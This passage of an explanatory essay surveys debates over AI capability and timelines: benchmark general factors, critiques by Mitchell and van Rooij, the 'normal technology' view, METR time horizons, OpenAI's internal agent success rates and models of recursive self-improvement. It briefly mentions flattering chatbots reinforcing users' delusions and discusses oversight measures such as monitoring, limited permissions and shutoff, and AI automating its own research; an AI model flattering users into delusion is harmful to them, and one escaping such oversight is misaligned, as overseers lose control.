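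Several groups have looked for such a factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests, then finding the single weighted score that accounts for the most variation in results. Besides Ilić and Gignac's study, examples include Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

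| Study | Models | Tests | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onward | about half |

The studies used different methods and tests, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to the choice of tests, which may not cover enough kinds of ability. Even so, Alexander is right that AI models' abilities have mostly risen together.

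Some of this comes from models improving over time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks of different kinds, but warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures, because a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any test. Krakauer therefore subtracted each benchmark's upward trend and tested whether models that were unusually good for their date on one benchmark were also unusually good on the others. They were, and one factor still explained 77% of the variation, so steady progress does not fully account for the common factor.

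Intelligence may still not be a single ability. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed a century ago that a general factor can appear in test scores even when no single ability produces it. If there are 100 unrelated skills and each test draws on 50 of them at random, any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. That is close to the human figure, although nothing in the example corresponds to general intelligence. There is further reason for caution with AI models, because companies train them on overlapping data and work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks.

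Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

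Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second pattern, which it calls "Claudiness". For their overall level, Anthropic's Claude models were good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits the company's focus on coding agents. Krakauer also found hints of growing specialization. One factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024, after reasoning models appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend.

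A good test would be a new benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer had trained for. If scores on it closely followed the general factor, that would favour the deep explanation. But, as Epoch AI says, outsiders don't know what the models have seen in training.

Pinker's view is closer to the contingent world. In that world, developers could still raise every score by paying for the right data and enough computing power. But learning one skill would help less with others, so progress would cost more and depend more on investment. That could delay AGI by years, particularly if the skills that matter most leave little data, but it would not rule it out.

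### Comparing minds with different strengths

None of this puts people and AI models on the same scale. Most people can solve the puzzles in the first ARC-AGI test and would fail a graduate chemistry exam, while models became good at such exams long before they could do the puzzles. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this combination of strengths and weaknesses "strange intelligence" and expect it to continue. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argue that reducing this to one number requires arbitrary choices. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable one would give it a very different score.

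Their argument doesn't favour the sceptics in particular. If AI is strange, even a very capable system will sometimes fail at something obvious, so a list of silly mistakes does not show that it is weak overall. Nor does a high IQ test score show that it can do much else.

The choice of formula matters less than it seems. Suppose a person scores 60 out of 100 at science and 90 at practical tasks. Whether a machine that scores 95 and 20 is smarter than the person depends on how much each skill counts, but a machine that scores 95 on both is smarter under any weighting. "Smarter than human" is therefore vague only for the first machine. The LEAP survey's threshold also avoids the need to weight skills, because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, as does the idea of a superhuman AI researcher, which has to excel at only one kind of work. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking avoids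 the problem too.

The objection is stronger against arguments that plot intelligence as a rising line, with mice, chimpanzees, Einstein and superintelligence at equal intervals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is some scale on which to measure it. Even a correct ranking would not be enough, because measuring growth also requires equal units. *General capability*, a forum post on measuring AI progress, notes that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. METR's time horizon has real units, but they are hours of human work on certain tasks. The claim that AI will be "a thousand times smarter" than people is unclear unless it specifies what AI will do a thousand times more of.

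### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies analogy and abstraction, asked why AI researchers have so often been overconfident. Her 2021 paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* blames four mistaken assumptions:

1. Progress on narrow tasks is progress toward general intelligence. Mitchell borrows a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.
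2. Things that are easy for people are easy for machines, and things that are hard for people are hard for machines. Computers beat the world chess champion long before they could match a small child at seeing and moving.
3. Words such as "learn", "understand" and "goal" mean the same thing for machines as for people. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension", a high score on it sounds like comprehension.
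4. Intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell thinks human thought depends on the body, emotions and social life, and doubts that a machine with as much computing power as a brain would need only the right software.

Her doubt directly challenges the biological anchors, because the estimate she quotes for that computing power comes from an earlier report by Carlsmith, and Cotra's forecast used the same figure.

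Mitchell was right about which abilities would come first. AI proved famous theorems before it could clear a dinner table. But this does little to reassure people who fear automated AI research, which is hard for humans and takes place mostly on computers. The monkey comparison is less convincing now. In 2021, many of AI's best-known successes were separate systems for games or protein folding, each useless outside its own field. Effective altruists now mostly extrapolate from models that do many kinds of work. This kind of progress could still reach a limit it can't pass, but critics have to say what that limit is, as LeCun and Chollet have tried to do.

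Her warning about words applies to both sides. Calling a model a "mere text predictor" prejudges its abilities as much as saying that it "understands". If general intelligence requires a body, AGI will not arrive until robots are much better, so this is another disagreement about timing. The mathematical results show that a machine can do at least some very demanding intellectual work without a body.

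### Large models as cultural technologies

In March 2025 the journal *Science* published *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others have learned, and argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. A market reduces what millions of buyers and sellers know to a price, and a bureaucracy reduces complicated lives to categories on a form. Similarly, a large model reduces an enormous body of text and images to statistical patterns, from which it can produce new summaries and combinations.

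People ask who gains from a market, what it leaves out and which institutions should restrain it, not whether it is smarter than a person. Farrell and colleagues want people to ask the same things about AI, and think that talk of superintelligent agents, from both enthusiasts and doomsayers, distracts from those questions.

Gopnik's research on children supports part of this case. In a 2023 study, she and two colleagues asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, giving them a choice of a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with drawing, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. The children and adults chose the teapot more often than most of the models did. Gopnik concluded that the models were good at passing on what people already knew but poor at discovering something new.

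This describes the first stage of training well. It fits later systems less well, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, including some that no person has solved. The comparison is also weaker for agents, which, unlike a book, can run code, check the result and try something else.

The article describes current models and does not address whether someone could build a different system that was an intelligent agent. It also does not show that large models are safe. Markets and bureaucracies can harm people unintentionally and be very hard to stop, as Farrell and Shalizi themselves argued in a 2023 essay for *The Economist*. An effective altruist could agree that a large model is a "cultural technology" and still worry about losing control of it.

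### The intractability theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can reach human-level AI by training on data. They argue that finding the right program by learning from examples would take an impossible amount of computing, though they do not deny that thinking is a form of computation. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, told the trade publication Computable that creating AGI with human-level cognition is "impossible".

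They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that does better than chance at choosing an acceptable behaviour:

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours acceptable in situation *s*, and *n* measures the size of a situation's description. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies are acceptable, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat 1% by the margin ε. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 ÷ n^d for some fixed *d*. The learning method may sometimes fail, as long as its probability of success meets the same kind of limit.

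This is a very weak standard for human-like behaviour, yet according to the theorem no efficient method can meet it in general. "Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some power of *n*. The proof starts from a problem that computer scientists have already shown to be hard. Given a supply of examples, the task is to tell whether some short program predicts all the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program did better than chance, a perfect short program would have to exist, and if her method kept failing, there would probably be none. Her method would therefore solve the hard problem efficiently, which nearly all experts believe is impossible.

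The weak point is the step from this result to human behaviour. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no efficient method works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviours, including patterns constructed to be as hard as possible. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and van Rooij and colleagues do not show that it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that any real learning system learns some patterns much more easily than others.

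This objection seems decisive. Nothing in the formal problem is specific to people, so the same proof would work if "human behaviour" were replaced with "labels on photographs of cats and dogs". Yet computers routinely learn to tell cats from dogs. The low bar further weakens the theorem's interpretation, since existing chatbots already choose acceptable replies far more often than chance. Their success suggests that what people write and do is much easier to learn from than the hardest patterns. This is consistent with the mathematics, which concerns those hardest patterns and how computing time grows as situations get larger.

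If the proof applied to human behaviour, it would be the strongest argument in this dispute against reaching AGI with present methods. It would still leave open other routes, such as the evolution that produced human brains, because the theorem covers only programs found by learning from examples.

Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that current AI systems are "decoys" which give people a distorted picture of their own minds. The theorem does not establish this, though it could still be true. But whether a system thinks as people do is separate from what it can accomplish. Pinker drew the same distinction in 2022, when he wrote that a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently, as aeroplanes do. A decoy that can do AI research would therefore still concern people who worry about automating that research.

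## The case that AI will change the world slowly, and the evidence from real work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to become far more capable than it is today, but they think society will take decades to absorb it and that people will stay in control throughout. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Kapoor, his frequent co-author, is about to become a professor at Berkeley. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that has become the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*. AI companies have since begun to publish figures on how well their systems do real work, so part of the disagreement can now be tested.

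### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, meaning that it is a tool and will spread through society much as earlier tools did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They offer this view as a description of AI now, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. The prediction is their median outcome, and they put no probabilities on it. They decline to look very far ahead, arguing that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for computers.

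Normal technologies can still cause harm and surprise people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that few observers foresaw AI companions or "AI psychosis", in which flattering chatbots seem to reinforce users' delusions. Many people predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, but by 2025 it had not.

A reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts much of the essay's reasoning about benchmarks and slow adoption but complains that Narayanan and Kapoor use it to play down AI's impact while denying that they do so. Part of this disagreement is about the word "normal", since someone who thinks AI will matter as much as electricity already expects an enormous change. The essay differs from *AI 2027* mainly on how fast the change will come and who will be in charge while it happens.

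### Why they expect it to take decades

The essay distinguishes invention, innovation and adoption, which people often conflate. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model (LLM). Innovation turns the method into a product, and adoption is the decision to use it. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, add a fourth stage, adaptation, in which people reorganise what they do around the product. In software, for example, researchers invented LLMs, companies built them into code editors, and individuals began to make simple apps for themselves. Adaptation might mean that everybody eventually uses software made just for them.

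Each stage has its own maximum speed. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but a bank that wants to use it has to connect it to old computer systems, satisfy regulators, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The standard historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

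Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Their essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which the hospital-software company Epic sold to many hospitals. The tool performed well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. Hospitals that have had this experience will want long trials before they trust the next tool, even if it tests well.

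### Ability, reliability and power

The sepsis tool also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish ability from reliability. A system has an ability if it can do a task, and it is reliable if it does the task every time or at least fails in ways that people can spot. Suppose an AI agent processes 200 invoices a day and gets 99% of them right. If nobody can tell which two are wrong, somebody has to check all 200, so the agent saves far less work than you would expect from its accuracy. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan described efforts to measure reliability separately from ability. He also wanted more uplift studies, which give a tool to some people but not others and compare the results.

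The tasks researchers can score most easily may also be the least like real jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the bar exam. A model that passes it has answered well-defined questions, while a lawyer spends much of the day finding out what the client's problem is. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of their essay, treats this as a general pattern and concludes that people who rely on benchmarks consistently overestimate AI's effect on the world.

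In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish ability from power, which they define as being able to change one's surroundings. Power depends on money, legal authority, physical access and other people's cooperation as well as on intelligence. An AI system with the skill to run a company can't run it unless somebody gives it the passwords and the right to sign contracts. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October interview with Narayanan, is named after this idea. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence can overcome these limits. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

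They conclude that people can keep control by fairly ordinary means. Organisations can audit AI systems, monitor them, give each one only the permissions its task requires and shut it off automatically when it behaves strangely. A growing share of human work would consist of this supervision. They also think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

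This argument is weakest on permissions, because people grant them under pressure. A company that lets an AI agent approve payments will work faster than a rival that makes a person approve each one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be good business. That is plausible for an unreliable system, but as mistakes become rarer, so do the losses that would persuade a company to keep human approval, and it may drop that approval well before doing so is safe.

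### Can AI do the adopting itself?

People who expect rapid change doubt that the history of electricity is a good guide, because a sufficiently capable AI might redesign the factory, retrain the workers and persuade the owner, none of which an electric motor could do. A company does not need to rebuild itself before hiring a good employee, because the employee learns how the company works and fits in. If AI systems could do that, they would remove many of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies.

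The *AI 2027* scenario relies on this idea in two ways. AI first takes over research at the company that built it, so it needs no outside customers at first. Later, superintelligent systems plan and direct a vast expansion of robot manufacturing, work that took human managers decades in the case of electricity.

The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that if AI can do everything a person can do, it can also manage other AI systems, and nothing is left to hold it back. The blogger has yet to hear why any particular human task should be beyond AI, and suggests automating whatever tasks remain by paying enough people to record themselves doing them, then training the next model on the recordings.

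That may well work for jobs that many people do at a computer in similar ways. It would work less well for the tasks Bouchard pointed to, which leave little data or keep changing. It also wouldn't remove obstacles unrelated to skill. Clinical trials would still take years, as Pinker's argument about experiments implies, and somebody with legal authority has to agree to each change and may refuse.

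These obstacles vary greatly between industries, and they are lowest at AI companies, whose staff understand the tools, pay little for them and can change their own procedures. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* shows how fast adoption can be there. Codex is the company's coding agent. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use, measured by the amount of text the models produced, rose 56-fold among OpenAI's active researchers, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. The average lawyer or recruiter there now gets more than 85% of that output from Codex rather than from an ordinary chatbot. The amount of text is a poor measure of useful work, but these figures show that organisations don't always take decades to change their habits.

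Slow diffusion is thus a much better argument about hospitals, courts and factories than about AI research.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor say after the proofs of 2026

Narayanan gave a keynote lecture in July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest meetings. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that the normal-technology view is right "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but says no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He does expect future jobs to be radically different.

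On 10 November, after the autumn's mathematical results, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of that transformation. They criticise people who treat superintelligence as all-powerful, including some of the AI industry's harshest critics, and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for example, they want to know whether trials could be faster.

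Kapoor and colleagues' main claim about current systems is that a "growing chasm" separates tasks whose results are easy to check from open-ended ones. In a project called CRUX, they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The team plans to repeat the exercise with newer models.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit their account, since formal proofs are easy to check. But the proofs also make that account less comforting, because they show that tasks with checkable answers include some of the hardest and most original work people do. A critic who thought such tasks were limited to exam questions and small software fixes should now expect AI to take over much more.

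Narayanan's condition about a discontinuity narrows the disagreement, as does the two sides' joint essay of 2025. *AI 2027* predicts such a discontinuity. If it happened, Narayanan would not have to defend the normal-technology view beyond that point. If it did not, *AI 2027* would offer little reason to expect superintelligence by 2028. The two sides still disagree about how likely AI is to automate AI research, and the most common evidence on that question is METR's time horizon.

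### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The version released in January, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had 228 tasks. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR counts the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR records how often each model succeeds.

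Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a smooth curve to each model's results. A simple way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. With *b* = 1 and a horizon of 12 hours, the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. These lengths are measured in human working time, and the model may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

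On the January version, a GPT-4 model from 2023 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The second figure was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. One reason is that long tasks are scarce and expensive to test on people. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of them and estimated the rest.

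METR's estimates also depend on which tasks it uses. When it replaced its earlier set of 170 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for the two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress looked faster, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131.

Two outside analyses in the autumn of 2026 tested other parts of the method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and including them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical skilled people, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models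 equally doesn't change how fast they improve. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using a more flexible curve, Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between two minutes and 30, but get steadily harder outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 came from crossing this easier range. That can't explain the growth since then, which took place above 30 minutes.

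So METR's figures are good evidence that AI has improved very quickly at tasks of this type. They are much weaker evidence of the exact length of task a given model can do, and they don't show whether the trend extends to other kinds of work.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR tried to address that last problem in November. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. They also added much longer tasks and some that require judgement.

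The models did worse on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

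Designing a good test is much closer to a senior researcher's work than repairing a program is, so this is better evidence for a gap than most of what critics had before. But the models are improving at this too. METR rated the designs of the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for the best models a year earlier. One year of progress on one task is too little to fit a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The progress does suggest that AI's judgement is improving, though it is still behind.

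### What OpenAI's agents finish at work

A company can avoid some of these problems by counting how often its agents finish the tasks that employees give them. OpenAI published such figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

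OpenAI had announced in an earlier report, published in September and also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with 46% on much shorter tasks, since an agent can finish some three-day jobs and fail at many three-hour ones. Saying that an agent "can do" a task is therefore little evidence of its reliability. OpenAI also warned in the report that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as its measures of activity, and said that people still set the priorities and judge the results.

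These figures give a rough growth rate for the horizon. If *b* is 1 in the formula above, a model's horizon is proportional to its odds of success on tasks of a fixed length. Those odds rose from 23:77 in March to 46:54 in October, about 2.85-fold in seven months, so the horizon doubled about every four and a half months. That is only a little slower than on METR's benchmark. Employees may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the true rate was faster.

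### Is Naam's comparison like for like?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, drew a very different conclusion three days later. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark forecasts with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. He used the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, and found these gaps:

| Benchmark or forecast | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
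|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Benchmark estimate for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The bottom row refers to a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

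The first row is the fairest, because it compares each company's model with itself. Even so, several things differ between the two sides.

Naam estimated the benchmark figures rather than taking them from METR's measurements. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and the past relationship between that index and METR's horizons. METR's own 80% figure for a model in the spring was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Newer models would presumably score higher, so 33 could still be right, but the result depends heavily on the estimate.

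Benchmark tasks also have solutions, while an employee may ask for something impossible or explain it badly. Such requests shorten a model's 80% horizon far more than its 50% horizon. Suppose the imaginary model with a 12-hour horizon would fail 15% of real tasks whatever their length, so that it can succeed at most 85% of the time. Its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to about eight and a half, but its 80% horizon falls from three hours to 45 minutes. If it would fail 20% of tasks whatever their length, it would have no 80% horizon.

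The gap between the benchmark and internal estimates is smaller at a 50% success rate than at 80%. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of around two and a half hours. Naam's benchmark estimate for the same model is about 6.6 hours at 80% (33 × 12 minutes), which would be about 26 hours at 50% if *b* = 1. The benchmark figure would then be roughly ten times the internal one, instead of 33 times.

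The largest difference may be whose working time is measured. METR's testers are skilled but usually new to the project. In its original 2025 paper on time horizons, METR reported that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular developers to fix problems in METR's own code. If OpenAI's hours are those of its own researchers, a task it lists at 12 minutes might take one of METR's testers 1 to 3.5 hours. That alone would cut the ratio of 33 to roughly 2 to 7.

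So the comparison is not like for like, and "33 times" does not measure how much benchmarks exaggerate. Naam is still right that METR's horizons are much too long for an employer thinking of replacing an experienced employee, who cares about that employee's time, not a newcomer's. The internal figures also show many failures on short tasks. If the simple formula relating success to task length held, a 50% horizon of two and a half hours would go with an 80% horizon of nearly 40 minutes, but Naam's figure is 12 minutes. This is what one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and reliability, although hopeless requests would produce the same pattern.

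OpenAI could find out which explanation is right by giving a random sample of the failed tasks to its own researchers. If the researchers finished nearly all of the tasks in the expected time, the failures would be due to the agents. If the researchers also failed at many, the 80% horizon would be a poor measure of what the agents can do.

As Naam acknowledges, his comparison also contains hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable figures. The *AI 2027* team's latest forecasts rely heavily on METR's redacted study of Anthropic, so Naam's evidence and theirs come largely from different companies.

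### Adoption outside the AI companies

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and its use at work is rising gradually. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, says people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" in his talk *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (November 2026).

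The Census share doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed its customer service to AI agents, so the share could stay at a quarter while use grew tenfold. Companies can also save money with AI but lose the extra profit when their competitors make the same savings and they all cut prices. But if AI were already replacing large amounts of skilled work across the economy, more than 37% of companies would probably have noticed some effect on profits.

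The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Writing code is only part of the work behind a release, which also includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. If writing code took up 36% of that work and AI made it 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase), while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise to 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8), or about 1.3 times their previous number, which matches the 30% increase. The researchers did not measure the 36%, which is the share that would make the two results consistent. The download figures suggest that demand for software is a further limit.

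Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this is what a normal technology looks like. theahura would answer that AI can do the remaining 64% too, once it is good enough. OpenAI's results suggest that in 2026 AI is still bad at some of that work and surprisingly good at other parts.

Price may also slow adoption. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays much less than its list prices and has unusual reasons to spend heavily, so few insurance companies would spend as much on AI for a claims adjuster.

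### Results that should change minds

Some evidence would count directly against the normal-technology view. If expert reviewers began to accept papers that agents had written without help in the CRUX exercises, the gap between checkable and open-ended work would be closing. Faster adoption would also count against the view, particularly in industries where mistakes have serious consequences, such as if hospitals in several countries let AI systems treat patients without a doctor's approval within a year or two of the systems' arrival. If Demirer, Musolff and Yang repeated their software study and found that releases and downloads had begun to grow as fast as code, AI would be removing the bottlenecks and not just moving work toward them.

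People who expect rapid change should become less confident if benchmark horizons reach months while OpenAI's agents still fail at half of the company's afternoon-long tasks, or if METR's models go a second year without producing useful test designs. The same is true if agents become reliable at long, messy work but companies still take many years to use them, because theahura would then be wrong to treat ability as the only question.

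Adoption is a late signal of what AI can do, because it also depends on price, permission and habit. In the conversation with Narayanan, Cotra suggested getting an earlier signal by building an agent that can do a task but is too slow and expensive to sell. Such an agent would not affect the Census figures. But if it could run a small company or a research project for a year, the remaining obstacles would be cost and permission, and the cost would probably fall.

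None of these results would settle whether AI is dangerous, because a company can use a powerful system internally long before the rest of the economy adopts it.

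## Whether AI can speed up AI research without limit

If an AI system speeds up its maker's research, the next system arrives sooner and may speed up research further. *AI 2027* depends on this loop, and Narayanan accepts that AI could stop being a normal technology once it improves itself. For decades people argued about the loop mostly from theory and the history of other fields. In November 2026 METR published a study of the loop inside Anthropic.

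### Good's argument and the modern model

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one. If a machine far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity, it would also surpass them at designing machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

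Even if each machine can design a better one, it doesn't follow that machines will improve without limit. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the last, but the total improvement never passes about 21%. Good's argument does not establish how quickly the gains shrink, or whether they shrink at all.

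Economists have a standard equation for this, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and others use the same kind of model for AI:

(1 ÷ A) × dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of *A*, the level of the software, which is roughly how much work a fixed set of chips can do. *S* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others, so doubling the effort less than doubles the growth rate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

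While people do the research, *S* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI did all of it, *S* would grow in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting *A* for *S* makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that factor is 2^(−0.1), or 0.93, so each doubling is about 7% quicker than the last. With β = 0.8 it is 2^0.2, or 1.15, so each doubling takes about 15% longer. If the first doubling takes six months, the two cases develop like this:

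| β (with λ = 0.6) | λ/β | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 months | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 10.1 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. In the first row, the doubling times shrink so steadily that any number of doublings fits into seven and a half years. Taken literally, this would make the software infinitely efficient by then, but in reality it would reach some physical limit first. In the second row, growth continues, but more and more slowly.

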